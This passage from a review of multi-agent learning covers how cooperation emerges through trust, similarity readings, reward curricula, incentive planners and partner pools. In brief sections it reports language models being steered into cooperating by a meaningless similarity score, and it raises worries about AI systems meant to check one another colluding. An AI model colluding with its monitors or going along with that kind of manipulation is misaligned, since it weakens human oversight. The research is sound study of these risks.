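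Neither the thesis nor the later paper reports varying the starting trust value. One of Chen's research questions is how initial trust affects cooperation, but the experiments change only the length of the greedy phase. Forced greed lowers trust, especially on the lower floors, but it also fills the agents' memories with greedy episodes, so it does not isolate the effect of trust. The recovery shows that trust can rebuild when the action rule already links trust to moderation, but not that selfish learners would move from distrust to cooperation on their own.

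### When agents have to learn to trust

In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied agents without such a rule. In their trust game, one agent, the trustor, can keep one unit of money or hand it to the other, the trustee. If the trustor hands it over, the money triples, and the trustee either returns half, leaving each with 1.5, or keeps all 3. In a single game, a selfish trustee keeps the money, so a selfish trustor should not hand it over. Two Q-learners played the game repeatedly, swapping roles each round. They began with random strategies and small random Q-values.

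Trust fell for about the first 100 rounds. Betrayal paid better at first, so trustees tended to betray and trustors stopped handing over money. Trustees then earned nothing whichever action they chose, so betrayal lost its advantage. As they began to return money, trustors began to trust again, and each change encouraged the other. The agents eventually learned a form of conditional cooperation in which trustors trusted partners who had last chosen to return money and refused those who had last chosen betrayal. This took about a million rounds and happened only when agents learned slowly and gave future rewards a high weight.

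Zheng and colleagues averaged these results over 500 runs but did not compare different starting levels of trust. The effect of any difference would have largely faded anyway, because after 100 rounds the agents still made 40 per cent of their choices at random and gave each new result a weight of 60 per cent. With fixed, lower rates, the agents reached a similar outcome much more slowly.

Trust may not recover if agents rarely meet the same partner twice. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) randomly matched 240 investors with 120 trustees in every round, and agents never changed roles. Trust and reputation started at 0.5. With payoffs fixed, the share of encounters in which an investor trusted and the trustee deserved it never averaged more than 21 per cent. At a range of medium to high returns on investment,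 this share peaked at 9 to 19 per cent before round 4,000, then fell to between 4 and 13 per cent by round 12,000.

An investor in this game met any given trustee only about once in 120 rounds. Trust had to fall from 0.5 to below one-third to count as low in the investor's Q-table, which took at least eight betrayals in a row. Refusing to trust was therefore a slow way to punish a particular trustee. Reputation was also a weak incentive, because at a typical return a single betrayal brought a trustee roughly ten times the immediate reward it could get from a better reputation. Both features may help explain why these agents did worse than the pairs in *Decoding trust*, although the two models differ in many other ways.

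### High initial trust and exploitation

High initial trust can sustain cooperation if the agents' rules already reward it, as they do for the threshold agents. For agents that must learn those rules, none of these experiments shows a benefit, and the comparison by Song and colleagues suggests a disadvantage. In the trust game, trust recovered because trustors withdrew it after being betrayed. If they had kept trusting, their partners would have had no reason to stop betraying them.

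In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) prove that a trustor facing a partner that does not learn should hand over everything if it expects to get back more than it gives, and nothing if it expects less. Suppose the money triples and the trustee returns half of it half the time. The trustor gets back 0.75 per unit on average, and their simulated trustors learned to give nothing. If the trustee returned everything half the time, the trustor would get back 1.5 per unit, and the simulated trustors learned to give everything. The starting level of trust does not change which choice is best, but a trustor that starts with high trust in a partner that returns too little loses money until it learns to give nothing.

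Chen tested IE-GS agents with an initial trust of 0.5 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against a partner that always defected, they cooperated in 4.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 1 per cent for tit-for-tat, and averaged slightly fewer points per round (0.96 compared with 0.99). A partner that cooperated for the first fifth of the game and then defected earned more per round against IE-GS (1.64 points) than against tit-for-tat (1.44), because IE-GS withdraws trust gradually. Even so, IE-GS scored slightly more than tit-for-tat against this partner, 1.47 to 1.39.

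How quickly trust changes may matter more than where it starts. In the Tower game, about 90 per cent of agents cooperated when trust responded quickly to food left by others (α = 0.1), but fewer than 75 per cent did when it responded a tenth as fast. Cooperation also rose from about 80 to 90 per cent when hunger reduced trust more strongly.

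## Pretraining agents to cooperate with their own copies

Agents that meet only once can't build trust over earlier rounds, but they may still be able to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each can see how similar the other is to itself. In 2022, researchers trained neural networks to do this using a pretraining method called Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random (CCDR). Pretrained pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of 28 runs, while none of the 26 pairs without pretraining did.

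### How similarity can make cooperation an equilibrium

Before acting, each agent sees a single noisy measure of how much the two agents' policies differ. Its policy can depend on this measure, so it can cooperate with similar partners and defect against different ones.

In the simplest version, each policy is a threshold. An agent's reading is the gap between its threshold and its partner's, plus random noise between 0 and 1, and the agent cooperates if the reading is no higher than its own threshold. An agent earns 1 if it defects and G if its partner cooperates. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, so no reading exceeds 1 and both agents always cooperate.

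Suppose one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The 0.1 gap between the two thresholds raises both agents' readings. Its partner then cooperates 90 per cent of the time, and the agent itself cooperates 80 per cent of the time. The agent gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.1 × G from its partner's, so it does not benefit from the change if G is at least 2.

Any threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if both agents use it, but so is always defecting. Stretching the noise over a wider range does no harm, because the agents can raise their thresholds in proportion. But if the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation is not an equilibrium, because only agents that ignore the reading would always cooperate, and a defector could exploit them.

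The number that agents observe must measure the difference between their policies. If it instead compared labels that the agents chose, a defector could adopt the cooperators' label, and every equilibrium would be mutual defection. "Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium" proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, agents that see only this number can sustain every outcome they could sustain by reading each other's full source code.

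### A prisoner's dilemma that is hard to play

To test whether networks could learn such policies, the developers needed a game in which cooperating was itself a skill. In their high-dimensional prisoner's dilemma, an agent receives ten numbers and outputs three. One fixed mathematical function gives the fully cooperative output for each input, and another gives the fully defecting output. An agent loses reward the further its own output is from defection, and five times as much the further its partner's output is from cooperation. The extreme cases have these payoffs:

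| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −6, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −6 | −5, −5 |

Each policy was a neural network with about 9,000 parameters that took ten numbers and the reading as inputs. To measure how much two networks differed, the developers averaged the distance between the networks' outputs over 50 test cases, each with its own ten numbers and hypothetical reading. They then added noise between 0 and 0.1 to what each agent saw.

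### Pretraining and the main phase

CCDR trains each network separately to do well in two situations at once. In the first, its partner is an exact copy, so the reading is 0 and the partner does whatever the network does. The best output is full cooperation, which earns −1 instead of −5. In the second, the partner is a randomly generated network, which is very different and does not reward cooperation, so the best output is defection. This stage had no noise and took 100 learning steps, or about 30 seconds per network on a laptop.

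The developers describe CCDR as a curriculum because the network solves two easier problems before it meets another trained agent. The pretraining objective does not measure whether the resulting policies form an equilibrium.

In the main phase, two separately pretrained networks took turns learning a best response. One stayed fixed while the other took up to 1,000 small steps, keeping only those that did not lower its own reward, and then they swapped, for 1,000 rounds. Each network now maximised only its own reward, so this phase also tested whether cooperation would last without the aid.

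### What happened without the warm start

The control runs skipped the pretraining and began the main phase from random networks.

| | Random start | CCDR start |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 26 | 28 |
| Runs reaching a partly cooperative equilibrium | 0 | 26 |
| Average reward | −5.26 | −2.77 |
| Standard deviation of reward | 0.20 | 1.19 |

A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In every control run, at least one agent earned less than −5, the payoff for mutual defection. The average of −2.77, which includes the two failures, is a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two agents in a pair usually earned almost the same, with an average difference of 0.04.

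The developers also checked whether the successful pairs had reached an equilibrium. They made 10,000 small random changes to each network and looked for any that raised its reward. They found none in 25 of the 26 pairs and three in the other. Straight after pretraining, nearly half of such changes had raised the reward. The main phase had therefore moved the agents from a cooperative policy that was not an equilibrium to one that was, at least compared with similar policies, though the test cannot rule out a better policy that is very different.

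The control removed both halves of CCDR together, so it does not show what each contributed. Training only against copies would probably not be enough, because the network would never be rewarded for defecting at high readings. Every run pretrained either both agents or neither, so the experiments do not show whether a designer who controls only one agent could get the same result.

### The bootstrapping problem

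Agents that start from random policies fail to learn cooperation because cooperating with similar agents and defecting against different ones is the best reply only to a partner that already does the same. If the partner ignores the similarity reading or responds to it in some other way, an agent does best to defect, so neither agent has a reason to adopt the cooperative policy first. Learning to reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma faces the same obstacle.

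Agents are unlikely to arrive at cooperation by chance here, because an agent would have to produce the right three outputs for each input, which a random network almost never does. Even if cooperating were as simple as pressing a button, both agents would still have to find the right way to use the reading by chance.

The cooperative equilibrium in this game has a basin of attraction, since pretrained agents stayed cooperative while learning selfishly. But random networks almost never start inside it. A warm start is most useful in this situation, because more training or more restarts from random networks would take very long to find an equilibrium that 30 seconds of pretraining brings within reach.

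### Why the agents partly unlearned cooperation

After pretraining, the agents cooperated almost fully. They lost part of that cooperation early in the main phase, and some pairs ended up cooperating only a little, even at low readings. Pretraining set the starting point for learning, and the agents' own rewards then determined how much cooperation survived.

The developers suspect that CCDR can leave agents too tolerant of differences. Telling a copy from a random network is easy, and it doesn't teach an agent to detect a trained partner that is nearly a copy but defects slightly more. They analyse a simplified model that shows why the response has to be steep. Suppose that an agent cooperates with probability 1 − x/a at a reading of x, so a smaller a means a steeper response. The noise is uniform between 0 and ε, and the measure compares the two policies at all readings from 0 to K, where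 K is larger than ε. Two agents with this policy are in equilibrium only if

1 + aK/ε ≤ G.

The ratio K/ε matters because an agent can limit its extra defections to readings between 0 and ε, the only ones that occur when the two policies are the same. These readings make up only part of the range that the measure covers, so the difference shown to the partner understates the one that harms it. If G is 5 and K is twice ε, a can be at most 2. The main experiment had a similar gap, with test readings of up to 0.2 but noise of at most 0.1, which may have let the agents defect a little without much effect on the measure.

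A steeper response also makes agents mistake more of the noise for a real difference, so they cooperate less. In the simplified model, two identical agents cooperate with probability 1 − ε/(2a). When ε is 0.1, making the response steeper by lowering a from 2 to 0.2 reduces this probability from 97.5 per cent to 75 per cent.

CCDR may also fail in other games because, as its developers point out, the best reply to a random opponent often does badly against a competent one. They also call the method's success only moderately robust to its settings. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) describes a related risk for policies pretrained in pairs on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that learned to always cooperate while training with a tit-for-tat partner looks successful, but a new partner can exploit it by always defecting. Tit-for-tat is safer because a partner's best reply to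 it is to cooperate.

### Opponent shaping instead of pretraining

LOLA can get around the bootstrapping problem without a warm start, because an agent that anticipates its partner's learning can gain by rewarding similarity before its partner does. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, found that LOLA learned to cooperate when agents could read each other's programs, while best-response learning did not. Those programs had a fixed structure with only a few adjustable values.

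LOLA was much less reliable with full neural networks. CCDR's developers tried 128 combinations of LOLA settings, with five runs of each, and followed each run with best-response learning. Only two combinations left both agents better off than mutual defection in at least three of the five runs. Those two succeeded in 13 and 12 of 20 further runs each, with average rewards of about −4.3 in the successful runs. CCDR succeeded in 93 per cent of runs and averaged −2.77 even with its failures included.

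LOLA sometimes learned much the same policy as CCDR, then unlearned it. Rewards swung widely during training, so whether a run counted as a success could depend on when it stopped. The developers suggest that better methods will need to consider incentives as LOLA does, but they did not report using LOLA to further train networks pretrained with CCDR.

### Where the similarity number could come from

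The CCDR experiment assumed an honest measure of difference. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, examined how to obtain such a measure for language models and how the models would respond to it. They told nine models how similar their partner's decision-making was, from 0 to 100 per cent, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of its answers, but never at 100 per cent.

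These models had no training phase in the game, and their reason to cooperate was different. In the CCDR game, an agent that changes its policy to defect more also raises the difference its partner sees. Here the score was fixed before either model chose, so cooperating made sense only if a model treated its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner would choose. Decision theorists dispute that principle. The payoff was 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If a partner copies a model's choice with probability b and otherwise defects, the expected payoff is 2b for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when b exceeds one-half. GPT 5.4 mini instead reasoned that defecting was better whatever its partner did.

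The source of the score made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the prompt said that the score came from dice rolls or coin tosses. A designer, or someone who wanted to exploit these models, could therefore use a meaningless number to get them to cooperate.

Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from how often two models gave the same answers, and the payoffs depended on which questions they used. Scores based on moral dilemmas led to average payoffs of 1.73. The models rarely agreed on difficult academic questions, and the resulting low scores led them to defect nearly always and earn an average of 1.02.

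Agents may not need to be given a similarity score. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that language-model agents that plan ahead consistently reach stable cooperation by inferring from their partners' behaviour that the partners are similar to them. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied 276 pairs of language models in eight games and found more cooperation between models with more similar internal representations. This is a correlation, though it held after they accounted for differences in the models' performance.

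Another option is to let agents inspect each other's programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret a partner's code, which avoids the need for formal proofs about its behavior. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, giving programs more information allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation and led replicator dynamics to select more of it. They are concerned about collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another, and a designer may want to limit what such systems know.

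## Curricula that change the rewards or the game

Agents that seldom learn to cooperate in one game may learn to do so easily in a similar game with different rewards. A designer can train them in the easier game until they cooperate, then move them to the original game, where they start with the policy they have learned. In a stag hunt, for example, the designer could remove the penalty for hunting stag alone, train both agents until they hunt stag, and then restore the penalty. Researchers have also given language models sequences of games, which a later section covers.

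Once the original rewards return, agents should keep cooperating if cooperation is an equilibrium of the original game and their policies lie inside that equilibrium's basin of attraction. If either condition fails, cooperation should decay, though perhaps slowly.

### Training on random rewards

The designer may not know which change to the rewards will help. Tang and colleagues therefore try many at random, in a method they call reward-randomised policy gradient:

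1. Write the reward as a weighted sum of a few events, and draw several random sets of weights. In the grid game Monster-Hunt, the events are catching the monster together, eating an apple and meeting the monster alone. Their original weights are 5, 2 and −2, and the random weights lie between −5 and 5.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each set of weights.
3. Have every pair play the original game, and keep the pair that earns the most there.
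4. Freeze that pair's policies and retrain only the value functions, which estimate future reward. These estimates still reflect the altered rewards and would otherwise distort the next round of learning.
5. Unfreeze the policies and continue training on the original rewards, which is called fine-tuning.

The last step also serves as a withdrawal test, because the agents go back to learning from the rewards under which ordinary training fails.

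For the stag hunt, Tang and colleagues prove that training on N random sets of payoffs has a probability of at least 1 − 0.6^N of producing at least one pair of agents that hunts stag, which is 99.4 per cent for ten sets. Unlike the number of random restarts needed in the original game, this bound does not depend on how risky that game is, because the agents do not train on it until later.

The 0.6 is slightly too low, though this matters little in practice. The proof counts a run as a success if both agents' probabilities of hunting stag rise at first. But in a quarter of the sampled games, hunting stag gives the higher reward only if the partner hunts hare, so the agents end up doing different things even if both probabilities initially rise. In another quarter, hunting stag gives the higher reward whatever the partner does, and the agents always learn it. In a third quarter, each agent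 does best to match its partner, and by symmetry half of all starts lead to stag. In the last quarter, hunting hare always gives the higher reward. The chance of success per set is therefore 3/8, so the chance of failure is 0.625 rather than 0.6, and the chance that at least one of ten sets succeeds is 99.1 per cent.

Picking the best pair by its results in the original game is essential, because many altered rewards teach agents behavior that does badly there. In the ten-round stag hunt where ordinary training earned pairs 20 points, a pair trained with rewards only for hunting stag together earned 74.8 of a possible 80 when it returned to the original payoffs. A pair trained with rewards for making different choices lost 470 points.

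In Monster-Hunt, the method found a better strategy than six alternatives, including ordinary policy gradient, training on shared rewards and several techniques that encourage exploration. Under some altered rewards, both agents walked to one square and waited for the monster. After fine-tuning, the agents always learned the best strategy, meeting and then chasing the monster together. In Escalation, where agents step together onto a series of marked squares, removing the penalty for a broken streak produced the best strategy without fine-tuning.

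The method also worked in the simplified Agar.io, where two agents can hunt together but the larger can eat the smaller. Tang and colleagues varied the reward for eating the partner and the weight on the partner's reward.

| Training | Reward (cooperative hunts), losing mass penalised | Reward (cooperative hunts), no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1.1 (0.5) | 3.6 (0.03) |
| Original rewards plus an exploration bonus | 2.8 (1.3) | 3.2 (0.04) |
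| Best of several pairs trained on the original rewards | 3.8 (1.9) | 3.3 (0.01) |
| Best pair trained on altered rewards | 3.8 (2.2) | 6.0 (1.6) |
| The same pair after fine-tuning | 4.3 (2.0) | 8.9 (2.0) |

The results are per-episode averages over three runs. When losing mass carried a penalty, training several ordinary pairs and keeping the best worked as well as altering the rewards, which did better only after fine-tuning. Without the penalty, ordinary training almost never produced cooperation, regardless of the number of pairs. The most useful change in that case was removing the reward for eating the partner while still training each agent on its own reward alone.

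Fine-tuning restored the reward for eating the partner, yet cooperative hunts became more frequent. The agents also ate each other more often, partly because they had learned to take turns giving up some of their mass. This fits the prediction if their cooperation is an equilibrium. Tang and colleagues believe it approximately is, and the main evidence is that further training did not break it.

The method requires a game whose rewards depend on a short list of events, and a designer who can change both agents' rewards. It also requires training separate agents for each set of reward weights. When Tang and colleagues trained a single policy on all the sets in Agar.io, it behaved almost the same whatever the weights.

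### Removing a penalty and restoring it

Agents can fail to cooperate even when they all receive the same reward and so cannot gain at each other's expense. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) studies one cause, called relative overgeneralisation. An agent that does not know what its partners will do judges each action by its average result over everything they might do. If the best joint action goes badly whenever any agent fails to take part, it can look worse on average than a safe action that achieves little.

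In their predator-prey game, two agents next to a prey must try to catch it at the same moment. The team gets 10 points if both try and loses 2 if only one does. Because the reward is shared, an agent that holds back still loses 2 points when its partner tries alone. By the stag hunt formula, trying has a higher expected reward than holding back only if the partner tries more than one-seventh of the time. If three agents had to act together and any failed attempt lost the team 2 points, each of the other two would have to try more than about 29 per cent of the time for trying to be the better choice.

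Shi and colleagues first train the agents with the penalty removed or reduced, and then restore it. If the agents do no better than agents trained on the full task alone, they try again with an intermediate penalty. They tested this with five runs per setting:

- With 8 predators, 8 prey and two agents needed per catch, the curriculum solved the task. So did WQMIX, one of three standard methods for training teams, while QMIX and QPLEX failed.
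- With 16 predators, 16 prey and three agents needed per catch, only the curriculum succeeded.
- On four StarCraft battle maps with a penalty for losing units, agents trained with the curriculum won nearly every battle. WQMIX won on one map, and the other two methods learned nothing useful on any.

A single stage without a penalty was enough in all these cases. The curriculum used QMIX, which failed on all these tasks without it. The curriculum also helped two policy gradient methods control simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents, although one method gained nothing on one robot.

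A good starting policy was not always enough when the penalty came back, because agents that were still exploring failed often, and learning from those failures could undo the policy. Shi and colleagues therefore also copied over the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agents keep learning from. Because the old records contain the rewards of the easier task, the penalty in effect returns gradually as new records replace them. Without the copied buffer, agents did worse in both predator-prey games and were less stable in StarCraft.

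The team's best joint policy is an equilibrium with or without the copied buffer, since no agent can gain by abandoning it. The difference is better explained by the policy's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which agents learn it. Agents can settle on cooperation in the easy game and still be close enough to the edge of the hard game's basin for exploration to push them out. The method's main limitation is that the designer needs an explicit penalty to reduce, which some tasks lack.

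### Paying for cooperation and then stopping

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) provides the cleanest test of the prediction. It adds a planning agent that watches two learners play and gives each a bonus or a fine of up to 3 points. The planner predicts how these bonuses and fines will change the learners' next update and chooses those that raise the learners' total reward. This is similar to LOLA, except that the planner does not try to benefit itself.

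The learners played three one-shot games with no memory of earlier rounds: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, an agent does best to defect against a cooperator but to cooperate with a defector. Mutual cooperation gave each learner a reward of 3, and mutual defection gave each a reward of 1. Each learner began with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating. After 4,000 episodes, Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the learners continue for another 4,000. The table shows the probability that both cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

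| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner on | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In this stag hunt, an agent gains 1 by joining a partner that hunts stag and loses 1 by hunting stag alone, so hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. The learners started below that threshold, at 25 per cent, and the planner raised them to more than 99 per cent. Cooperation lasted, as both conditions were met: it was an equilibrium, and the learners were above the threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it collapsed.

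The results in Chicken varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, which suggests that many pairs were still losing their cooperation. That could explain the 53.8 per cent figure even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken either. The loss would be slow because defecting against a cooperator gains only half a point, compared with 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and policy gradient agents are slow to change a policy they follow almost all the time.

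Small payments from the planner also don't mean that the agents can cooperate without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to fining defection, which cost less once defection was rare. Its payments fell towards zero, but cooperation collapsed without the planner because the threat of a fine had kept the agents cooperating.

Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner that could only move rewards from one learner to the other. In the stag hunt, average mutual cooperation dropped to 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. Seven successful runs and three complete failures would give almost exactly those figures. This planner cannot make hunting stag together more rewarding for both agents at once, so some pairs may never have crossed the threshold.

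### Gifts that disappear during training

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let the agents make the payments themselves. When an agent chooses its action in the game, it can also give its partner some of its own reward, usually 10 points.

An agent in a one-shot game always earns more by making the same choice without giving a gift. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that the game with gifts has the same equilibria without random play as the original game, and that nobody gives gifts in them. Selfish agents therefore stop giving without the designer's intervention. In one training run that began with frequent gifts, the gifts died out and the agents ended up hunting stag together. The same result means that adding gifts to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium.

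Wang and colleagues trained 1,024 pairs or groups of deep Q-learners in each setting of a stag hunt and counted how many ended up hunting stag. In this game, hunting stag together earns a reward of 2, and hunting hare always earns 1.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone pays −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Hunting alone pays −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone pays −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
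| −6, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| −6, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| −6, repeated for ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most in the riskiest two-player games, but about four-fifths of pairs still failed. The slight loss in the least risky game could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder.

They explain the benefit by saying that a gift makes hunting stag less risky for the agent that receives it. But in their one-shot game, the agent receives the gift whatever it does, so the gift raises its payoffs for stag and hare by the same amount and doesn't change the threshold for hunting stag.

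The learning rule is a likelier explanation, at least for the basins that Wang and colleagues calculated with exact policy gradients. Under this rule, an action gains strength in proportion to how often the agent takes it and how far its payoff exceeds the agent's average. An agent that often gives away 10 points has a low average, so the payoffs for stag and hare without a gift can both exceed it. The action the agent already chooses more often may then gain more strength, even if its payoff is slightly lower. An agent that hunts stag more often than hare can therefore move towards stag while its partner is still below the threshold.

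### Incentives that have to stay

Some incentives make cooperation rewarding only while they are in force. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes DRIVE, a method in which agents adjust their rewards by comparing them. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour sends back the gap between its own average reward and the one it received, and both agents add that gap to their rewards or subtract it.

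Suppose mutual cooperation pays −1, mutual defection pays −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3. If one agent keeps exploiting the other, the defector reports 0 and its partner replies with −3. The defector's reward then becomes −3 and its partner's becomes 0. After this swap, cooperating is better whatever the partner does.

The swap still works if all the rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, because the gap grows or shrinks with them. By contrast, MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of constant value, needs a token worth at least 1 in this game and at least 5 if every reward becomes five times as large. Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards in four ways during training, with 20 runs each. Cooperation under DRIVE held up or quickly recovered, while MATE lost much of its cooperation in nearly every case.

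Raising the rewards without raising the token in effect withdraws part of the aid, and the loss of cooperation fits the prediction for a prisoner's dilemma. But MATE also did worse when the rewards shrank, even though its tokens were then more than large enough, so the size of the incentive can't be the only cause.

In a prisoner's dilemma, DRIVE is better seen as a permanent change to the game than as a stage in a curriculum. Altmann and colleagues did not train agents with DRIVE and then remove it, but they point out that if no agent follows the protocol, the adjustments vanish and mutual defection can again be an equilibrium. False reports could also impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation.

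### Growing groups and stakes among people

Economists have tested gradual approaches with people. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used a weak-link game. Prosocial agents coordinated poorly in this type of game because the lowest effort in the group limits what everyone earns. In Weber's version, each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7. If all choose 7, each earns $0.90, and if all choose 1, each earns $0.30. Someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 loses $0.30.

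Large groups find this much harder than pairs. If the only options were 1 and 7, choosing 7 would be worthwhile only if there were at least a 50 per cent chance that everyone else would choose it too. In a pair, the partner would have to choose 7 at least half the time. In a group of 12, each of the other 11 players would have to choose it about 94 per cent of the time. In earlier experiments, 86 per cent of pairs had reached the best outcome by the fifth round, while all seven groups of 14 to 16 people had fallen to the lowest effort.

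Weber therefore started with pairs and added people, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12.

| | Sessions | Lowest effort in the fourth round with 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Started with 12 people | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, and newcomers saw the group's past results | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, and newcomers did not see them | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The minimum eventually fell to 1 in all five groups that started large. Three of the nine groups whose newcomers saw the past results still had a minimum of 7 when they reached full size. Growth alone did not help, since the minimum in every group with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. Newcomers seem to need a reason to expect high effort, and the existing members need to know that the newcomers have that reason.

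The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparisons with the other two conditions fall just short of the usual standard of significance when each session is counted as one observation. In one group, the minimum effort had dropped by 1 after earlier additions, so several members began to expect a drop and lowered their effort whenever someone joined.

Growing a group slowly does not help one that is already large and stuck, but raising the rewards for coordination can. Brandts and Cooper (2006) tested this in *A Change Would Do You Good*, with groups that had settled into low effort. Coordination improved, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Making a visible change may therefore matter more than how large it is, perhaps because it gives everyone a reason to try again at the same time.

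In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) kept groups at four people and raised the stakes. In each of 12 rounds, every player could contribute a set number of points (the stake) or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice what they had put in. If anyone didn't, those who had contributed lost what they had put in. Players knew the current stake but not the later ones.

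| Stakes | Groups | Groups succeeding in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points throughout | 18 | 16.7% |
| 2 points for six rounds, then 14 | 18 | 33.3% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 points, then 14 | 18 | 61.1% |

Two of the 18 experimental sessions used a top stake of 12. The gradual groups did best, though their lead over the groups with a sudden jump was only five groups out of 18. Ye and colleagues also ran ten groups at the high stake with a larger participation fee, to separate the effect of the schedule from that of having more money.

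Raising the stakes works differently from adding people or restoring a penalty. A player gains as much from success as they lose from failure, so contributing yields an average gain if the chance that all the others contribute is above one-half, whatever the stake. The size of the stake matters because people expect others to be more willing to risk 2 points than 14, and each success makes them more confident about the next, slightly larger step. Simple learning agents have no such expectations. Multiplying all their rewards by the same number may change how fast they learn, but not which action earns more reward, so this result in people is weak evidence that raising stakes gradually would help such agents.

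After the 12 rounds, Ye and colleagues shuffled everyone into new groups and kept the stake at its highest level. People from the gradual groups were 12.2 percentage points more likely than the others to contribute in the first round in their new groups. But many of their new partners came from groups that had failed, and as their contributions went unrewarded, the people from the gradual groups became less likely to contribute.

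## Curricula that change the training partners

A designer can change who the agents train with while keeping the game and its rewards the same. The choice of partners works like a starting condition because it determines which behaviour earns the most reward early on. In the stag hunt, a partner that always hunts stag teaches an agent to hunt stag. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner that always cooperates teaches it to defect, while a tit-for-tat partner teaches it to cooperate. When the agent later meets other learners, it starts with the policy it learned with its earlier partners.

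### A pool of random partners

Agents can learn to cooperate even when their training partners are not cooperative. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 100 rounds per game. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each agent 1 point and mutual defection earned 0. A lone defector earned 2 points and its partner lost 1. Each agent's network processed the whole history of the current game, so the agent could adapt to its partner during the game without changing the network's weights, an ability called in-context learning.

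Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed partners. A fixed partner's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of partner it faced.

These fixed partners give an agent little direct reason to cooperate. An agent that always defects against them earns 1 per round on average, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Given how Weis and colleagues drew the probabilities, always cooperating does better in the long run than always defecting against only about 7 per cent of the partners. The pool mainly rewards an agent for working out how its partner responds and adjusting to it.

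Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy gradient method. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict what happens next in a game, including the agent's own actions. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and makes the action with the better simulated result more likely. It then retrains the network on the games it has played, and repeats this cycle 30 times. PPI agents also received initial training on 200,000 games between random fixed partners, which still make up about a quarter of the training data at the end.

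Over ten runs with each algorithm, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another. But partway through training, they still often defected against fixed partners that did not reciprocate.

### From extortion to cooperation

To find out why the agents cooperated, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages. They first trained PPI agents only against the fixed partners. These agents learned to identify a partner's behaviour within a game and switch to the best reply.

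Weis and colleagues then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for a partner while keeping most of the gains. Suppose an extortionist cooperates in 70 per cent of rounds if its partner always cooperates, but defects if the partner refuses. When the partner cooperates, it earns 0.4 per round and the extortionist earns 1.3, but the partner earns nothing if it refuses. An agent that adapts to its partner will therefore cooperate, so learning to adapt makes it vulnerable to extortion. In the experiment, the PPI extortionist earned about 0.9 per round and an A2C version about 1.25.

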